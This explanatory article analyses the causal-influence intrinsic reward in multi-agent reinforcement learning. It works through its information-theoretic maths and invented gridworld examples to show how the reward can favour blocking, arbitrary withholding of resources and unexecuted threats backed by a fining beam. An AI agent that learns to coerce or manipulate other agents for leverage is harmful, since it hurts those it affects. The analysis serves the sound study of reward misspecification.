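# Why rewards for influencing other agents can incentivize manipulation and coercion

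## What does it mean to reward an agent for influencing another?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it a high numerical reward. Often several agents learn in a shared environment, and some researchers have given such agents an extra reward for changing what the others do. *Intrinsic Social Motivation via Causal Influence in Multi-Agent RL* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) gives a formula for this reward, and a revised version of the paper was presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2019. The agent that earns the extra reward is called the influencer, and the agent whose behaviour changes is called the target.

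### Agents that learn from reward

At each time step an agent observes part of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which may be zero or negative. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Policies are usually probabilistic, so an agent with a given view might walk forward 70 per cent of the time and turn left the other 30. Training shifts these probabilities towards actions that raise the agent's return, which is the sum of its future rewards with later ones counting for less. Jaques and colleagues multiply each reward by 0.99 for every step of delay, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

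When several agents share an environment, it responds to their combined actions, so each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do. Usually, each agent still maximises only its own return. This works badly in a social dilemma, where each individual gains by acting selfishly but everyone would do better if all cooperated. The textbook example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each make a single choice.

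Jaques and colleagues used two games, Cleanup and Harvest, that extend the same structure over many steps. In both, five agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for every apple they collect. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent cannot pick apples while it cleans. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when fewer are left nearby, so greedy picking depletes the supply. In both games, agents can also fire a "fining beam", which takes 1 point from the agent that fires it and 50 from the agent it hits.

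### Measuring influence in bits

To reward influence, a designer must quantify it, and this section uses a measure from information theory. *Empowerment*, an introductory survey by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), describes the standard quantities, three of which matter here.

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone observes it. For an outcome X that takes each value x with probability p(x),

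H(X) = − Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because its outcome is easier to guess, and a coin with two heads has none.

Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one set of probabilities, P, lies from another, Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)].

Suppose a friend looks at a fair coin you can't see and calls out the result, but misreads it one time in ten. Before the call, heads and tails each have probability 0.5. After a call of "heads", the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and the divergence of the new pair from the old is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 bits. Divergence is zero when the two pairs are identical and positive otherwise. It also depends on the order, so the divergence of the old pair from the new is 0.74 bits.

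Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where the last term is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. In the coin example the uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the call and the coin share 0.53 bits. That equals the divergence just computed, and the match is no accident, since mutual information is the average divergence between what one believes after the news and what one believed before it. A friend who calls at random shares 0 bits with the coin. One who reliably calls the opposite of what the coin shows shares a full bit, because a listener who knows the habit can always work out the truth.

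### The influence reward, step by step

The calculation starts when the influencer acts. In the basic version of the experiment, influencers move before their targets within each time step, and the target receives the influencer's action as an input. The target's neural network uses that action, the target's own view of the grid and its memory of earlier steps to produce probabilities for its next move. If a is the influencer's action, b is the target's, and z is all the other inputs to the target's decision, the target's actual policy at this moment is p(b | a, z).

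The procedure then replaces a with counterfactual actions, meaning other actions that the influencer could have taken, and runs the target's network again for each with z unchanged. Holding z fixed makes the result a measure of causation rather than correlation. Two agents that see the same apple will both walk towards it, so their movements will correlate even if neither responds to the other. When only the influencer's action varies, any difference in the target's probabilities must come from that action.

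The procedure then averages these hypothetical responses, weighting each counterfactual action ã by the probability that the influencer would have chosen it. The average is the target's marginal policy:

p(b | z) = Σ p(b | ã, z) p(ã | z), summed over the actions ã.

Jaques and colleagues describe the target's marginal policy as the policy it would have if it did not consider the influencer. Strictly, the marginal policy is the target's policy averaged over the actions the influencer might have taken, which can differ from what the target would do if the influencer were absent.

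The influence reward, c, is the divergence between the two policies:

c = D( p(b | a, z) ‖ p(b | z) ).

In an example with invented numbers, an influencer advances a quarter of the time and turns on the spot otherwise. Its target goes to the orchard with probability 0.9 after seeing it advance and 0.1 after seeing it turn, so the marginal probability of going to the orchard is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. Advancing raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.9 and earns the influencer a reward of 1.15 bits, while turning lowers it to 0.1 and earns 0.17 bits. Both rewards are positive even though the two actions push the target in opposite directions, and the rarer action earns more because the target's response to it is further from the average.

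Over many steps the influencer collects 1.15 bits a quarter of the time and 0.17 bits the rest, about 0.41 bits per step. The mutual information between the two agents' actions is also 0.41 bits, and Jaques and colleagues prove that the equality holds in general. The mutual information, given z, is

I(A; B | z) = Σ p(a | z) D( p(b | a, z) ‖ p(b | z) ), summed over the actions a,

and the divergence inside the sum is exactly the influence reward for action a. An influencer that draws its actions from its policy therefore earns the mutual information in expectation. The team paid out the reward for each action separately, and not the average, so that the influencer could more easily learn which of its actions had the effect. They add that whether a trained policy really ends up maximising mutual information depends on how the learning unfolds.

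The influencer's total reward is a weighted sum,

r = αe + βc,

where e is the environmental reward (apples and fines, in these games) and the weights α and β set how much each part counts. In the best runs of the basic version β was 0.146 for Cleanup and 0.224 for Harvest, and the team phased the influence term in gradually during training. The target's own reward appears in neither term.

The team also tried other measures of the distance between the two policies and reported that the choice made little difference. The best basic run in Cleanup used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that does not average to the mutual information between the actions. That run also rewarded the target for being influenced. The best run in Harvest used pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of p(b | a, z) / p(b | z) for the single pair of actions that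 occurred, which does average to the mutual information.

The basic version needs a central controller with access to the target's network, which is unrealistic when different organisations build the agents. Jaques and colleagues therefore gave each agent an internal model that learns to predict other agents' next actions from their observed behaviour. The influencer feeds counterfactual actions into this model and computes its reward from the predicted responses. It receives this reward only for influencing agents within its field of view, because its predictions about them are more likely to be accurate. Every agent can then be both an influencer and a target, but each is rewarded for the influence its own model estimates. A third version rewards agents for influencing others through messages instead of movements.

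### Empowerment and transfer empowerment

The influence reward has an older relative that concerns a single agent and its surroundings. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, looked for a general-purpose measure that would spare designers from inventing a new goal for each case, and proposed the information-theoretic capacity of an agent's "actuation channel". The phrase treats acting as a kind of signalling, with the agent's actions as the transmitted signal and its own later observations as the received one. Capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the actions could produce:

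empowerment = max I(S; A), over all distributions p(a),

where A is an action, or a sequence of actions fixed in advance, and S is what the agent observes afterwards.

Salge and colleagues motivate the measure with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, because it leaves them better prepared. When every action has one certain outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. For example, suppose an agent in a grid maze can step in four directions or stand still, and looks one step ahead. On an open square it can end up in five places, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a dead end it can only stay or leave, so its empowerment is 1 bit. With walls on all four sides, its empowerment is 0. It is also 0 if the outcome is pure noise whatever the agent does.

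Because of the maximisation, empowerment measures what an agent could do, so an agent that stands still on the open square keeps its 2.3 bits. Apart from the maximisation, the mathematics is nearly the same as for the influence reward. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) gives the capacity as an average log-ratio between the next state's probability given the action and its probability with the action averaged out, maximised over the action probabilities. Replacing the next state with the target's action and dropping the maximisation gives the expected influence reward.

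Transfer empowerment extends the capacity measure to two agents. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018), a study of computer-controlled adversaries in video games, defines it as the potential influence of one agent's actions on what another agent will later observe. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the potential influence on the other agent's next action. An agent can change what another observes just by altering the other's surroundings, but it can normally affect the other's action only through that agent's senses and policy. The 2020 paper also rewards the agent being influenced instead of the one influencing it, so agents are rewarded for being responsive to a partner.

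| Measure | Effect of | Effect on | Actual or potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence reward | Influencer's action | Target's choice of action | Actual, for the action just taken |
| Empowerment | Agent's own actions | Its own later observations | Potential |
| Transfer empowerment | One agent's actions | Another agent's later observations (in one variant, its next action) | Potential |

Jaques and colleagues note that, to the extent that their reward approximates the mutual information, the influencer is rewarded for having empowerment over the target's actions. Rewarding actual influence still differs in practice from rewarding potential influence. Van der Heiden and colleagues point out that the mutual information between two agents' actions can never exceed the entropy of the more predictable agent's actions. An influencer that settles on one good action and repeats it therefore earns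 no reward for actual influence, however attentive its target. Its transfer empowerment, which measures potential influence, can stay high because the target would still react if the action changed. Van der Heiden and colleagues preferred this measure because they worried that a reward for actual influence would keep agents varying their behaviour after they had found a good strategy.

### Why the reward was proposed

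Jaques and colleagues rewarded influence to encourage cooperation. Agents that maximise only their own return struggle in games like Cleanup and Harvest, and earlier remedies required information that an agent may not have. In 2018, Hughes and colleagues had penalised agents for earning much more or less than the rest of the group, which requires each agent to see everyone's rewards. Jaques and colleagues considered this unrealistic for applications such as self-driving cars from rival manufacturers. An influence reward requires only the other agents' actions, and the team hypothesised that agents rewarded for affecting one another would learn to coordinate. They reported that in the basic version the group's total reward rose from 89 to 190 in Cleanup and from 485 to 1,073 in Harvest, compared with agents trained on environmental reward alone, and that some influencers learned to use their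 movements to signal where apples were.

Two agents that lift a box together must respond to each other, so influence is arguably necessary for cooperation, but Jaques and colleagues warn that it may not be sufficient: "it may be possible to influence another agent without helping it." Their example is an agent that gains influence by threatening others with the fining beam. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that an agent earns the reward whether or not the effect benefits itself or its targets. Jaques and colleagues believe that threats did not emerge in their games because sharing information was the most effective way to gain influence and required giving up the least environmental reward. If that explanation is right, the trade-offs in Cleanup and Harvest prevented threats, rather than the influence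 term, and threats could emerge in an environment where they require giving up less reward than sharing information does.

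## Why does the reward not distinguish help from harm?

An influencer can compute its influence reward from the target's policy (or a prediction of it), the action the influencer took and the probabilities of the actions it might have taken instead. The calculation does not require the target's own reward. Jaques and colleagues present this as an advantage, but it also means that an influencer can earn the same reward for making the target worse off as for making it better off.

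### What the formula leaves out

Written out in full, the influence reward for an action a is

c = Σ p(b | a, z) log₂ [ p(b | a, z) / p(b | z) ], summed over the target's actions b.

Every term in the influence reward is a probability of something the target might do. If a designer changed the game so that the target lost a point wherever it used to gain one, but left the target's trained policy unchanged, the influence reward for every action would stay the same.

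The reward also has no negative values with which to mark harm. For any positive number x, ln x is at most x − 1, so for two sets of probabilities P and Q,

Σ P(b) ln [Q(b) / P(b)] ≤ Σ P(b) [Q(b) / P(b) − 1] = Σ Q(b) − Σ P(b) ≤ 0.

The expression on the left is the negative of the divergence of P from Q, written in natural logarithms (which changes only the unit), so the divergence is never below zero. Mutual information is a weighted average of such divergences, so it cannot be negative either. The lowest possible influence reward is therefore 0, which an influencer earns when its action makes no difference to the target. Hurting the target in a way that changes its behaviour always earns more from this term than leaving it alone.

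Pointwise mutual information, the variant used in the best basic Harvest run, can be negative for a single step. This happens when the target does something that the influencer's action had made less likely, which could be good or bad for the target. In the earlier example, the target goes to the orchard with probability 0.9 after seeing the influencer advance, and with probability 0.3 on average. If it goes, the influencer scores log₂(0.9/0.3), or 1.58 bits. One time in ten it does something else, and the influencer scores log₂(0.1/0.7), or −2.81 bits. The average over both outcomes is 1.15 bits, the same as the divergence.

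Swapping the names of the target's actions also leaves the reward unchanged, because the sum contains the same terms in a different order. A target that avoids the orchard with probability 0.9 when the influencer advances and 0.1 when it turns gives the influencer the same 1.15 bits as a target that goes there with those probabilities. The Jensen–Shannon divergence and pointwise mutual information have the same property, so replacing one measure with another, as Jaques and colleagues did in their experiments, cannot make the reward sensitive to the target's welfare.

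### Pointing and blocking

In an example with invented payoffs, an influencer goes left or right with equal probability, and the target's move depends entirely on what the influencer does.

In the first case, an apple worth 1 point is hidden on the left or the right. Only the influencer can see it, so the target on its own would have to guess and would average 0.5 points. The influencer moves towards the apple, and the target follows and gets 1 point.

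In the second case, there are two patches, each with fruit worth 0.5. The target would pick both if left alone, for a payoff of 1. The influencer occupies one patch and eats the fruit there. The target goes to the other patch, and its payoff falls to 0.5.

The influence reward is the same in both cases. Given the influencer's action, the target makes one move with probability 1. Averaged over the influencer's two actions, the probability of that move is 0.5, so the divergence is 1 × log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit. The second case is the first with the target's two moves swapped, so the target goes the opposite way from the influencer instead of following it.

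A target trained to maximise its own return may change course even when the influencer has made it worse off. Once the influencer is standing in one patch, the blocked target's best move is to go to the free one, but this move is only the best available in the situation the influencer has created. Whether the influencer helped or harmed the target depends on how this situation compares with the one the target would otherwise have faced. The target's policy doesn't contain that information, because it gives the best action in each situation but not the return that action brings.

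Help and harm also both earn nothing when they leave the target's actions unchanged. Suppose the target walks a fixed route whatever the influencer does. If the influencer puts extra fruit on the route, the target's payoff doubles, but the influence reward is 0. The reward is also 0 if the influencer secretly removes half the fruit.

| Influencer's action | Target's response | Target's payoff | Influence reward |
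|---|---|---|---|
| Points to a hidden apple | Follows | 0.5 → 1 | 1 bit |
| Occupies one of two patches | Goes to the other | 1 → 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Adds fruit to a fixed route | None | 0.5 → 1 | 0 bits |
| Removes fruit from a fixed route | None | 1 → 0.5 | 0 bits |

Delayed help can go unrewarded for a similar reason. The formula covers only the target's next choice of action, in the same time step or the one after. In Cleanup, an agent that cleans the river makes apples grow for everybody, but it earns influence reward for this only if the sight of it cleaning changes another agent's next action.

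Jaques and colleagues ran a small test in which influencing another agent also meant helping it. One agent starts inside a closed box, and another can either open the box or keep eating apples, which never run out. Once its policy had settled, an agent trained on environmental reward alone opened the box in 0 per cent of runs. With the influence reward, it did so in 88 per cent, usually within the first few steps, and its influence reward spiked when the box opened. The team calls the effect "in this case, prosocial", an important qualification because the influencer's one special action, opening the box, was helpful. The test shows that the reward favours actions with strong effects, but it could not show whether the influencer would choose a helpful action over a harmful one with an equally strong effect.

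### The same criticism in later work

Other researchers have made the same point while proposing their own measures. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) calls the Kullback–Leibler divergence "metric-agnostic", meaning that it ignores how far apart two outcomes are. The paper argues that the divergence therefore misses how the target's behaviour changes, and that an agent rewarded for it cannot selectively steer others towards actions with better returns. It concludes that the divergence has limited use for encouraging cooperation. That conclusion is harder to reconcile with the gains in Cleanup and Harvest, unless something else in those games was steering the influence in a useful direction.

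Shah and colleagues observe that an agent is rewarded for influence whether or not anyone benefits, and they contrast this with their own approach, which is based on empowerment. In their approach, a designer chooses whether an agent should raise its own empowerment ("egoistic") or another agent's ("altruistic"). The influence reward does not offer this choice.

*Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shows in trained agents that the amount of influence can differ from its value. Two agents explore a maze with three closed rooms and earn a reward only by reaching one particular room. One switch opens all three doors, and each room also has a switch for its own door, so an agent standing on a switch can change where the other can go. The experiment compared a reward based on mutual information, between one agent's state and action and the other's next state,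 with a reward that also counts the other agent's expected return. After 7,400 training updates, the information-based reward was still similar for all three doors, while the value-based reward was higher for the door that led to the goal.

The two useless doors were a distraction but harmed nobody, so the experiment bears on the difference between useful and useless influence and only indirectly on harm. Wang and colleagues also found that the information-based reward worked better than the value-based one on tasks where every opportunity for influence was relevant to the goal. Ignoring value matters little when all the available influence is useful.

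### What decides the direction

If the influence reward does not distinguish help from harm, something else must. The designer could choose between them by hand. In *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (2018), an agent called Alice pursues a goal while another agent, Bob, observes. Alice can learn to signal the goal or hide it, depending on whether training raises or lowers the mutual information between the goal and Alice's behaviour. The paper describes the generality of mutual information as "at once its biggest strength and weakness". Alice can prepare for Bob without a model of Bob, but more information leads to more reward only under certain conditions, such as when Bob's whole task is to guess which of two goals Alice has.

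Jaques and colleagues always reward influence positively, so in their method the direction has to come from the environmental part of the total reward, r = αe + βc. Suppose an influencer can affect the target in a helpful way or a harmful way. It does better with the harmful way if

β (c_harm − c_help) > α (e_help − e_harm).

The left side is the extra influence that harm brings, and the right side is the environmental reward that the influencer gives up by choosing harm. The target's payoff appears on neither side, so it can affect the choice only if helping or harming the target also changes what the influencer receives.

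When both options bring equal influence, as pointing and blocking do, the left side is zero and the influencer's own reward determines which option is better for it. In the illustration, pointing gains the influencer nothing, while blocking gains it fruit worth 0.5, so it does better by blocking. If the owner of the blocked patch could fine it 1 point, it would do better by pointing. The influence reward is the same in all these cases.

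The weights on the two parts of the reward matter when one option brings more influence than the other. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that whether cooperation emerges may depend on the task and on the balance between these parts. Their best settings varied widely. In Harvest, the influence weight β was 0.224 in the basic version and 2.521 in the version where agents predict one another's actions. If the environmental weight α is 1, an action that loses the influencer one apple raises its total reward in the basic version only if it adds more than about 4.5 bits of influence, while about 0.4 bits is enough in the other version. Both runs achieved high group rewards, so a large β does not by itself produce harm, but it does give the influencer an incentive to give up far more environmental reward for influence of any kind.

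The weight on environmental reward, α, can be zero. In the best Cleanup run with messages, the part of each agent that chose messages was rewarded only for influence. The environmental reward therefore did not directly shape the messages, and any pressure to make them useful had to come from how listeners responded.

### When agents share a reward

Many later methods that reward influence avoid this problem because they train teams in which all agents receive the same environmental reward. The influence term still doesn't distinguish help from harm, but an agent that harms a teammate in a way that lowers the team's score also lowers its own.

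Du, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent the team's reward plus a weighted sum of its influence on the others. They measure influence as the mutual information between the agent's action and a teammate's next state. This measure is never negative and would count a harmful effect as much as a helpful one. They write that the influence term leads agents to states where they can affect others positively, but it is the team reward that favors helpful effects, and it seems to need to outweigh the influence term. In a predator–prey task with five predators, they tried influence weights from 0 to 0.5 and got the best results with 0.01.

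Park, Lee and Han (2025), in *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reward agents for changing their surroundings instead of one another's actions. In one of their tasks, two agents must push the same box to a wall because neither can move it far alone. The influence term compares how far the box moves with how far it would be expected to move if one of the agents acted at random. It uses the absolute size of the movement, so a push to the left scores the same as an equal push to the right. A shared reward of 100 when a box reaches the wall makes one push better than another. The unsigned influence term was very useful here, since the full method solved the task and the same learning algorithm failed without the term.

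If the two agents in the pointing and blocking example share a reward equal to the sum of their payoffs, pointing raises that reward by 0.5. Blocking leaves it unchanged, because the influencer's gain of 0.5 cancels the target's loss. The influencer now does better by pointing, although its influence reward is still 1 bit either way.

Even in a team, a reward for influence can conflict with the shared goal. *PMIC* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2022) introduces a game in which two agents can rescue one of three targets. The team scores 11 points for rescuing A together, 7 for B and 5 for C, but loses 30 if one agent goes for A and the other for B. Agents that have settled on B are well coordinated, and they must break that coordination to reach A. The paper tests two existing methods that maximise mutual information, though not the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues. Both settled on the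 inferior rescues more often than PMIC's own method, which strengthens the link between agents' behaviour in high-scoring episodes and weakens it in low-scoring ones. By the measures the two methods used, rescuing B or C could even count as more correlated than rescuing A. The index of cooperation in *Emergent cooperation through mutual information maximization* (2020) accounts for this by multiplying the correlation between agents' actions by the whole group's reward.

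A shared reward also protects only the group's total, so the best policy for a team can be to sacrifice one of its members. Jaques and colleagues trained agents on their own environmental reward plus a share of everyone else's. Group totals rose in both Cleanup and Harvest, but individual returns became extremely unequal. Every Cleanup run in which the group scored more than 20 points left at least one agent with a return of zero or less. Agents outside the team have no protection. In the predator–prey task of Du and colleagues, only the predators learn to maximise the shared reward, and the prey's losses do not reduce it.

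This is also a reason to be careful about treating group totals as evidence that influence helped its targets. Harvest has a solution in which one agent never learns to collect apples and the total is very high because one fewer agent depletes the supply. Jaques and colleagues excluded such runs. They also weighted the totals by how equally the agents shared the reward, and the agents trained with influence still scored higher. That makes it less likely that the gains in the main experiments came from leaving a few agents worse off.

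Agents whose interests diverge have no shared reward. For example, two delivery robots from competing firms each gain if the other gives way. Zhou and colleagues note that such mixed motives rule out the common training methods designed for cooperative teams. A designer could create a shared reward by adding the agents' payoffs together, but that requires access to everyone's payoffs, which the influence reward was meant to make unnecessary. The alternative is to let the influence term be positive or negative, for example by using value influence, which is the change in the target's expected return. *PIMAEX* (2025) instead multiplies influence by the target's reward, and *CARGO* (2026) combines it with the team value of the influenced action.

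### Indifference and malice

The influence reward has no term for the target's payoff, so it rewards neither helping nor harming the target in itself. A malicious agent's reward would instead rise as the target's payoff fell. If two actions bring the influencer equal influence and equal environmental reward, it has no reason to prefer the one that hurts the target, and chance in training may decide between them.

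Whether an agent is malicious or indifferent affects how hard it is to prevent harm. A malicious agent will give up reward to hurt its target, so a penalty must outweigh the value it places on the harm. Any penalty for harm will make an indifferent agent help instead, provided that the two actions are otherwise equally rewarded. But harming the target will often earn more. Blocking may bring in fruit, or an influencer may gain extra influence by being erratic, so that its target has to keep reacting. To prevent harm in these cases, the penalty has to exceed α times the extra environmental reward plus β times the extra influence.

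## How can withholding, threats and unpredictability earn influence?

The influence reward favours actions that the target cannot predict. An agent that controls something the target needs can make its actions unpredictable by sometimes granting it and sometimes refusing it. Without this incentive, an agent that ignored the target's welfare could still treat the target well.

### Why a predictable influencer earns nothing

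Mutual information is symmetric, so a designer can also compute the expected influence reward from the influencer's side:

I(A; B | z) = H(A | z) − H(A | B, z).

The first term is the uncertainty about the influencer's action given the background z, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the target's response is also known. Entropy is never negative, so the expected reward cannot exceed H(A | z). An influencer that always does the same thing therefore earns nothing, as van der Heiden and colleagues pointed out.

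A similar ceiling applies to each single action. The marginal policy is an average in which action a has weight p(a | z), so p(b | z) is at least p(a | z) p(b | a, z). The ratio inside the logarithm of the influence reward is then at most 1/p(a | z), which gives

c(a) ≤ log₂ [1 / p(a | z)].

An action the influencer takes half the time can earn at most 1 bit, while one it takes once in a hundred steps can earn up to 6.64 bits.

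Suppose an influencer controls a gate in front of the only food. At each step it opens the gate with probability p and otherwise shuts it. The target looks at the gate and goes to the food only if it is open. The target's move therefore shows exactly what the influencer did, so each of the influencer's actions earns the largest influence reward possible for that action. This example is invented, and its figures come from applying the formula, not from an experiment.

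| Gate open | Reward per opening | Reward per closing | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 bits | – | 0 bits |
| 90% of steps | 0.152 bits | 3.32 bits | 0.469 bits |
| 50% of steps | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 10% of steps | 3.32 bits | 0.152 bits | 0.469 bits |
| Never | – | 0 bits | 0 bits |

When the influencer opens the gate on 90 per cent of steps, the other 10 per cent bring in about 71 per cent of its influence reward. Training makes well-rewarded actions more frequent, so the influencer will shut the gate more often. Each closing earns less as closings become more common, and the two actions earn the same only when the gate is open half the time. The rarer action always earns more, so if the gate were open on only 10 per cent of steps, training would favour opening it. An influencer that always feeds the target or always starves it earns no influence reward. The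 reward is highest when the gate is open half the time, which gives the target half the food it could have had.

Whether an influencer is unpredictable depends on z, the target's view and memory. An influencer can follow a strict rule and still be unpredictable to the target if the rule depends on something the target can't see. In a Cleanup run that Jaques and colleagues describe, the influencer moved only when it was going after an apple, while the other agents wandered as they waited. A nearby agent that saw the influencer move could infer that there was an apple beyond its own view, and an agent that had been cleaning the river could infer that no apples had appeared if the influencer didn't move towards the apple patch.

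That influencer's unpredictability came from the apples, and its targets could make use of it, whereas the gatekeeper creates unpredictability that its target would be better off without. The influence reward does not distinguish between the two. However, a gatekeeper that opened and shut the gate on a fixed timetable would earn nothing if the target could remember enough to work out the timetable.

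### How much withholding is worth

An influencer rewarded only for influence would keep the gate open half the time, but environmental reward can change this. Suppose the influencer gains v on every step when the gate is open, perhaps because a well-fed target cleans the river. The calculation is simpler with natural logarithms, which measure entropy in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The influencer's expected reward per step is then

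α v p + β H(p), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives αv + β ln[(1 − p)/p] = 0, and so

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−αv/β)).

If αv/β is 1, meaning that an open gate is worth as much to the influencer as 1 nat of influence, the best policy shuts the gate 27 per cent of the time. The influencer then gives up 27 per cent of its environmental reward, but its total reward is 31 per cent higher than if it always left the gate open. If the ratio is 3, the best policy shuts the gate 4.7 per cent of the time, and if it is 10, about once in 22,000 steps.

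The figure never reaches zero, because each closing earns more as closings become rarer. A fine for shutting the gate has the same effect as a larger v, so it reduces withholding but never removes the incentive for it. In practice, the difference between rare closings and none may not matter. Training is noisy, and an agent could easily learn to leave the gate open permanently when the best policy shuts it once in 22,000 steps.

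The influence weights that Jaques and colleagues used in Harvest show roughly how large this effect could be. If α is 1 and an open gate is worth one apple, the influencer would shut the gate on 1.1 per cent of steps with a β of 0.224, and on 40 per cent with a β of 2.521. (If β multiplies bits instead of nats, the figures are 4.3 and 43 per cent.) Harvest has no gate, so these figures are not predictions about the game.

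Designers often add a small reward for entropy because an agent that varies its actions explores more. In the best basic Harvest run, this bonus had a weight of 0.00025, and the influence term's weight was about 900 times as large. When a target responds perfectly, the influence term has the same mathematical form as an entropy bonus. But the influence term rewards variation only in actions to which the target responds.

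Under the same formula, the premium on variation harms a target whose influencer would otherwise feed it, but it can help one whose influencer would rather keep the food for itself. In that second case v is negative, and the influencer would never open the gate for environmental reward alone. With αv/β at −1, it opens the gate 27 per cent of the time. The box experiment of Jaques and colleagues resembles this case, since agents without the influence reward never released their trapped companion and most agents with it did. If the experiment applied the formula as written, the spike in influence at the opening also implies that the influencer had not been certain to open the box at that moment, because a certain opening would have earned no influence reward.

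### Dependence and uncertainty among people

*Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) described power between people in similar terms long before anyone trained agents for influence. It equates one party's power over another with the other's dependence on it. A party is more dependent the more it wants something the other can grant or deny, and less dependent the more easily it can get the same thing elsewhere. One of the paper's examples is a home builder who needs a loan. The lender's power grows with the builder's desire for the house and shrinks as other lenders become available.

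The gatekeeper's influence depends on the same two quantities. If an identical, unfenced patch of food grew next to the gate, the target could go there on every step. The state of the gate would then not affect the target's choice, and the gatekeeper would earn nothing.

Emerson defines power as the amount of resistance that one party could overcome in the other, and says that it need not show in every encounter. Power in this sense is potential influence, whereas the influence reward measures actual influence. A gatekeeper that always opens the gate keeps all its power, and its transfer empowerment would still be 1 bit, but its influence reward is zero. An agent rewarded for potential influence only needs to keep control of the gate, while an agent rewarded for actual influence also has to use that control.

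In *Le Phénomène bureaucratique* (1964), the French sociologist Michel Crozier concluded that a person's power over others depends on how unpredictably that person behaves and on controlling some uncertainty that matters to the common goals. The chapter *The Bureaucratic System of Organization* describes what happens when neither condition holds. In two public organisations he studied, a clerical agency and a state-run industrial monopoly, rules specified each task, and seniority largely determined job allocation and promotion. Supervisors had little power over their subordinates because they could not treat one differently from another. The rules also fixed the subordinates' own conduct, which left them little to bargain with.

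No set of rules covered everything, and whoever controlled the remaining uncertainties had considerable power. The fewer uncertainties remained, the greater that power was. Crozier mentions low-ranking employees whose opinion could decide important matters because of their position. Staff could also stop using the discretion on which the work depended. In a *grève du zèle*, they brought an office to a standstill by following every regulation to the letter. According to Crozier, people tried to make themselves indispensable and keep their private arrangements secret because their power depended on others not knowing what to expect.

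Crozier and Friedberg (1980), in *Actors and Systems*, call uncertainty the basic resource in any bargaining. They distinguish "objective" uncertainties, such as those in technology and markets, from "artificial" ones that arise from the distribution of authority, information channels or legal constraints. If an agent opens and shuts a gate at random only to earn influence, the uncertainty it creates is artificial.

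People can also gain power by reducing uncertainty for others. In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, Hickson attributes a department's power to how well it copes with uncertainty, combined with how hard it is to replace and how central it is to other departments' work. An agent that points to a hidden apple similarly reduces its target's uncertainty, and it earns the same 1 bit as a gatekeeper that opens the gate half the time.

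The comparison with organisations is limited because the groups Crozier studied used uncertainty to obtain or defend something else, such as privileges or independence. An influencer rewarded for influence gains from the leverage itself, so it has an incentive to create uncertainty even when it wants nothing else from the target.

### Threats that the influencer never carries out

A threat can give an otherwise indifferent target a reason to care what the influencer does. (Whether a conditional penalty counts as a threat depends on the baseline used to judge it.) In another invented example, the influencer demands at each step that the target go left or right, choosing each with equal probability. The target loses 1 point if it obeys, perhaps because it has to leave an apple behind. If it refuses, the influencer fires a beam with probability 0.1. The beam takes 50 points from the target and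 1 from the influencer, as the fining beam does in Cleanup and Harvest.

Refusing loses the target 0.1 × 50 = 5 points on average, so a target that has learned this will obey. Any firing probability above 0.02 would be enough to make it obey. The influencer's demand now fully determines the target's move, which earns the influencer 1 bit per step. Without the threat, the target would have ignored the demands and the influencer would have earned nothing from them. The influencer earns more with a wider choice of demands, such as 3 bits with eight equally likely demands that are each obeyed exactly.

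Since the target always obeys, the beam never fires. An observer would see an agent that responds promptly to its partner's signals, and would never see a punishment. The target still scores 1 point less per step than it would if left alone.

A promise could produce the same obedience, but the influencer would have to offer the target more than 1 point for each act of compliance and, if it kept its word, give up those points every time. With a successful threat, the influencer loses no points. Both earn 1 bit per step, so the difference in environmental reward favours the threat. Cleanup and Harvest also give agents a beam that takes points away, but none that gives points to others.

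However, a target that doubts the influencer will fire may refuse. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear deterrence, points out in *The Art of Commitment* that a threat can succeed almost regardless of how much carrying it out would hurt the threatener, as long as the other side believes it. But firing loses the influencer 1 point and brings no immediate environmental reward, so an influencer that considered only the present step would not fire once the target had refused.

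Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, describes ways to make a threat credible, including reducing one's own freedom of action and changing one's future payoffs. The influence reward can change the influencer's future payoffs. With future rewards discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, 1 bit on every later step is worth 99 bits today, or about 22 points at a β of 0.224. If a single shot restored the target's obedience, the influencer would gain far more than the 1 point it gave up by firing. The influence term can therefore give the influencer a reason to carry out a punishment that environmental reward alone would not justify.

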